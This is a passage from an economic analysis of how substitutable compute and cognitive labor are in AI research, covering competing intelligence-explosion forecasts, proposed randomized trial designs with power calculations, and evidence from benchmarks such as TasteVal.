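The assumption about σ matters more in this model than the initial speed-up suggests. Cobb-Douglas gives an eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labor if progress rises with labor to the power of about 0.31. The equal-weights CES formula gives roughly the same speed-up with a ρ of −0.25 and no penalty for parallel work. But another thousandfold increase in labor would speed up progress more than eightfold again under Cobb-Douglas, and only 1.7-fold under the CES formula. A modeler therefore can't choose between the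 two based on a researcher's guess about the first speed-up, even if the guess is accurate.

Even modelers who agree on σ can disagree about an explosion. Ho and Whitfill also used a σ of 1 as their baseline, but got a return of 0.32 when only labor grows, about a quarter of Forethought's median. One reason is that Forethought adjusts its estimate for AI becoming smarter over time, while the growth calculation for OpenAI does not. The size of that adjustment may matter as much as the choice between σ = 0.8 and σ = 1.

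The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, before the panel study existed, and relied on interviews. AI researchers told the project they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Forethought reports that this answer, along with some other assumptions, implies a 21-fold speed-up in software progress from 900 times the labor. In a separate estimate, AI 2027 allows for compute bottlenecks and still gets a 417-fold speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. If labor and compute have equal weights, even unlimited labor could not produce a speed-up that large at any ρ below about −0.11, so the forecast requires either near-Cobb-Douglas substitution or researchers who get far more out of each experiment.

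A November 2025 paper by Whitfill and co-authors goes much further in the other direction, treating experiment compute as the only research input. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, because extra AI researchers add nothing by themselves. The assumption is close to what the frontier-experiments estimate implies for a lab with plenty of labor, but far from the estimate of 2.58 in the same panel study.

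None of these forecasts uses 2.58 or −0.10 as its value of σ. Modelers who reported changing their minds did so in response to arguments. Davidson moved toward a higher ρ because of Greenblatt's figures on past growth, and Whitfill recalculated one of the two panel estimates in response to Davidson's point about cheaper experiments. The recalculated value, 0.89, is within Davidson's range, but the recalculation appears to understate σ.

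## Experiments that would measure substitutability directly

At the end of their paper, Whitfill and Wu wrote that they planned to run randomized trials to estimate σ, λ and φ. A trial would avoid most of the problems with the company data. The experimenters would decide how much labor and compute each team gets, so they wouldn't have to infer research compute from the size of released models or assume that labs minimize costs. They would also measure how much progress each team makes, which the company data don't include.

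Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued more generally that theoretical models, conceptual arguments and statistics on existing data had yielded most of what they could, and that experiments were now the best way to learn more. They did not expect experiments to settle the debate, because researchers might still interpret the results with flawed models.

### The proposed designs

Ho and Whitfill suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much software innovation each achieves. They also proposed testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, since compute is less of a bottleneck if most of them carry over.

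Cunningham and colleagues proposed giving teams random amounts of both labor and experimental compute. They conceded that this would be expensive and suggested using AI labor in place of human labor. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But managers may answer inaccurately. Kwa (2026) mentions a trial in which software developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

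AI labor is much cheaper than human labor. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), human experts and AI models designed machine-learning experiments for the same tasks. A human run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run by the best model cost $282. At those rates, a hundred runs would cost about $900,000 with people and $28,000 with AI.

### From results to σ

A single comparison cannot determine σ. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Assuming no penalty for parallel work, that guess is consistent with σ = 0.71 if compute has 79 percent of the weight in the CES formula, σ = 1 if it has 70 percent, and σ = 2.58 if it has 54 percent.

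A trial with four groups of teams can separate these cases. One group gets the normal amounts of labor and compute, one gets twice the labor, one gets twice the compute, and one gets twice as much of both. With constant returns to scale, the last group should progress 2^λ times as fast as the first, whatever σ is. This gives λ. The gains from doubling only one input are

Labor doubled: [γ + (1 − γ)2^ρ]^(λ/ρ)

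Compute doubled: [γ2^ρ + (1 − γ)]^(λ/ρ)

With λ known, these are two equations in two unknowns, γ and ρ, and ρ gives σ.

These equations also imply a simple test, which compares the gain from doubling both labor and compute with the product of the gains from doubling each alone. If the gain from doubling both is larger, each input helps more when the other grows too, so labor and compute are complements. If it is smaller, they are substitutes. The test works for any γ and λ.

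Suppose that doubling labor makes teams 1.3 times as fast and doubling compute makes them 1.5 times as fast, for a product of 1.95. If doubling both makes teams 2.0 times as fast, σ is about 0.8, but if it makes them 1.9 times as fast, σ is about 1.3. A 5 percent error in one measurement can therefore make complements look like substitutes.

Randomly assigning teams at least three different compute budgets can also show whether σ is above 1, even if labor stays fixed. The next table shows how much each tenfold increase in compute speeds up a team, assuming equal weights and a λ of 1.

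| σ | From a tenth of the normal budget to the normal budget | From the normal budget to ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.3 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.71 | 4.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |

If labor and compute are complements, adding labor helps a team with plenty of compute more than a team with little, because the team with plenty of compute runs short of labor. If they are substitutes, adding labor helps the team with little compute more.

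### How big the changes have to be

Doubling an input, as in the managers' survey, is too small a change to distinguish most of the elasticities that people argue about. The next table shows how extra labor changes research input when compute stays fixed, again with equal weights and a λ of 1.

| σ | ρ | Twice the labor | Ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
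| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |

Doubling a team's labor could reveal whether researchers and compute are near-perfect complements, as the frontier-experiments specification found, because the team would then gain almost nothing. Mild complements would be harder to distinguish from strong substitutes, since the results in those two cases would differ by only 6 percent.

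The number of teams a trial needs depends on how much teams with the same resources differ from one another. Suppose they typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.65. The next table shows how many teams each group needs in a trial comparing normal teams with teams that get extra labor, using the usual standards of 5 percent significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

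| Values of σ to tell apart | Teams per group, labor doubled | Teams per group, labor multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.71 | 65 | 6 |
| 0.71 and 2.58 | 1,070 | 10 |
| 0.71 and 1 | 6,800 | 60 |

This calculation treats γ and λ as known. The four-group design doesn't require knowing them, and with equal weights it needs about the same total number of teams. Distinguishing 0.71 from 2.58 by doubling inputs would take about 2,100 teams. That would cost roughly $600,000 at the cost of an AI run in *TasteVal*, or $20 million at the cost of a human run. With tenfold changes, 20 teams would be enough, at a cost of about $6,000 or $180,000. These figures exclude the cost of the extra labor and compute.

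Few labs could give a team ten times its usual staff, but any lab could cut a team's compute to a tenth. Under constant returns to scale, the cut would be an equivalent test because it also raises the ratio of researchers to compute tenfold, and it saves money.

But in research by AI agents, labor may have far less than half of the weight. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign in which the chips cost about $10,800 and running the agents cost $1,074, or 9 percent of the total. The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for jobs to finish. If labor's weight is also 9 percent, multiplying labor by ten raises research input 1.15-fold at a σ of 0.71 and 1.49-fold at a σ of 2.58. Distinguishing between those two increases would take 57 teams per group instead of 10.

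### The closest experiment so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly varied both labor and compute. *TasteVal* (October 2026) comes closest, but it varies only the labor and gives everyone the same compute.

Its eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning language models. The human or AI model describes experiments in words, and a separate AI model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They compared how much compute the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time and the model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

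In the part most relevant to σ, they tested one model, Claude Opus 5.0, with different amounts of thinking. Its multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. By these figures, thinking harder cut the compute needed for a given result by more than half. In another version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the one at maximum effort, with a 95 percent interval of 0.86 to 2.18, and cost 53 percent more in total. (Its listed multiplier is 2.11, but the overall figures seem to come from different sets of tasks, so the direct comparison is safer.)

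If thinking and compute were perfect complements and compute were the scarce input, extra thinking would have saved no compute. So the results are evidence against a σ of zero for small tasks like these. They do not give a value for σ, because that requires knowing how the savings change when compute becomes scarcer or more plentiful. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if the runs had ended early, but a run that stops after 10 hours of chip time has also done only part of its thinking, so the ratio of labor to compute hardly changes.

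Part of the savings may come from predicting results, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. The version that had to keep thinking often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed conditions for stopping it early. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

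Newer models also need less compute. The best one, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. If this carries over to frontier labs, better AI researchers would ease a shortage of compute even at a low σ. But a multiplier of 2 in *TasteVal* means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, which is not the same as reaching it with half as many chips.

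### Small models and frontier models

To be affordable for many teams, a trial has to use small models, and its results may not hold for large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that the Transformer greatly improves performance at high training compute but only modestly at low compute. A team limited to small runs might reject an idea like this, which works much better at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

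A trial in which every team improves a model of the same size also cannot distinguish the compute specification from the frontier-experiments specification, because they differ only when model size changes. Experimenters could randomly assign model size as well. Suppose one team gets ten times the usual compute but has to improve a model that takes ten times as much compute to train. It can run no more near-frontier experiments than a team with the usual compute and model size, so under the frontier-experiments specification it should progress no faster. Under the compute specification, it should progress as fast as any other team with ten times the compute.

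Nobody has proposed this exact test, but it needs only a range of sizes, so a lab could start well below the frontier. Ho and Whitfill note that checking whether the answer still holds at the frontier would take enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

### Measuring progress fairly

Random variation can make extra compute look more useful than it is. METR (2026) had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents' best scores overstated their progress, and for two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent gains vanished when METR retested the final algorithms. A team with more compute can run more experiments and so has more chances of a lucky result. A trial should therefore retest every team's final algorithm.

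Faster teams also use up the easy improvements sooner, so their lead shrinks over a long trial. With random compute budgets, this makes labor and compute look more like complements, because the largest budgets seem to add little. In the four-group design, it makes them look more like substitutes, because the gain from doubling both inputs shrinks the most. Under the growth equation, experimenters can avoid both errors by measuring how long each team takes to reach the same improvement, instead of how far it gets in a fixed time.

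### Adaptation and AI labor

Short trials probably underestimate σ, because teams need time to learn how to use an unusual mix of inputs. People adapted noticeably during *TasteVal*, where a typical human run took 67 hours of work. An automated monitor rejected experiment descriptions that broke the rules, most often for being too vague, and the rejection rate fell by 69 percent between the first and last 10 hours of chip time. A lab that suddenly had ten times the labor would have much more to learn.

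Using AI agents as the labor would also make the results harder to interpret. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, so returns on spending fall more steeply for agents than for humans. If a trial multiplied agent labor by ten and progress barely changed, compute could have been short, or the agents might have stopped producing useful ideas. The experimenters could check by giving some of those teams more compute. If progress still barely changed, a shortage of compute was not the cause.

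Agents also waste compute. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that eight models from leading labs used only 52 percent of their chip time for work needed to reach the answer. If extra thinking mainly reduces this waste, a trial would find more substitution than a well-run human lab could achieve. The project also built a simulated chip that replays recorded training runs, which made hundreds of trials practical. But recorded runs presumably cannot show what a new algorithm would do.

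A trial with AI agents is in one way more relevant than a trial with people, because AI labor is what would multiply in an intelligence explosion. But today's agents may be a poor guide to later ones. In the best human runs in *TasteVal*, participants first measured random variation and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component.

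Trials with people are hard to organize for other reasons. According to Kwa, METR could not run a newer trial of AI's effect on productivity because developers strongly preferred to work with AI. Researchers may be just as unwilling to accept randomly assigned cuts to their compute, and a lab would have to slow down some of its own projects.

Even a successful trial with tenfold changes could not show whether σ would stay the same for a thousandfold increase in labor. A commenter on *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, the forum post with Whitfill and Wu's first estimates, warned that a forecast has to cover many more orders of magnitude than the data do.
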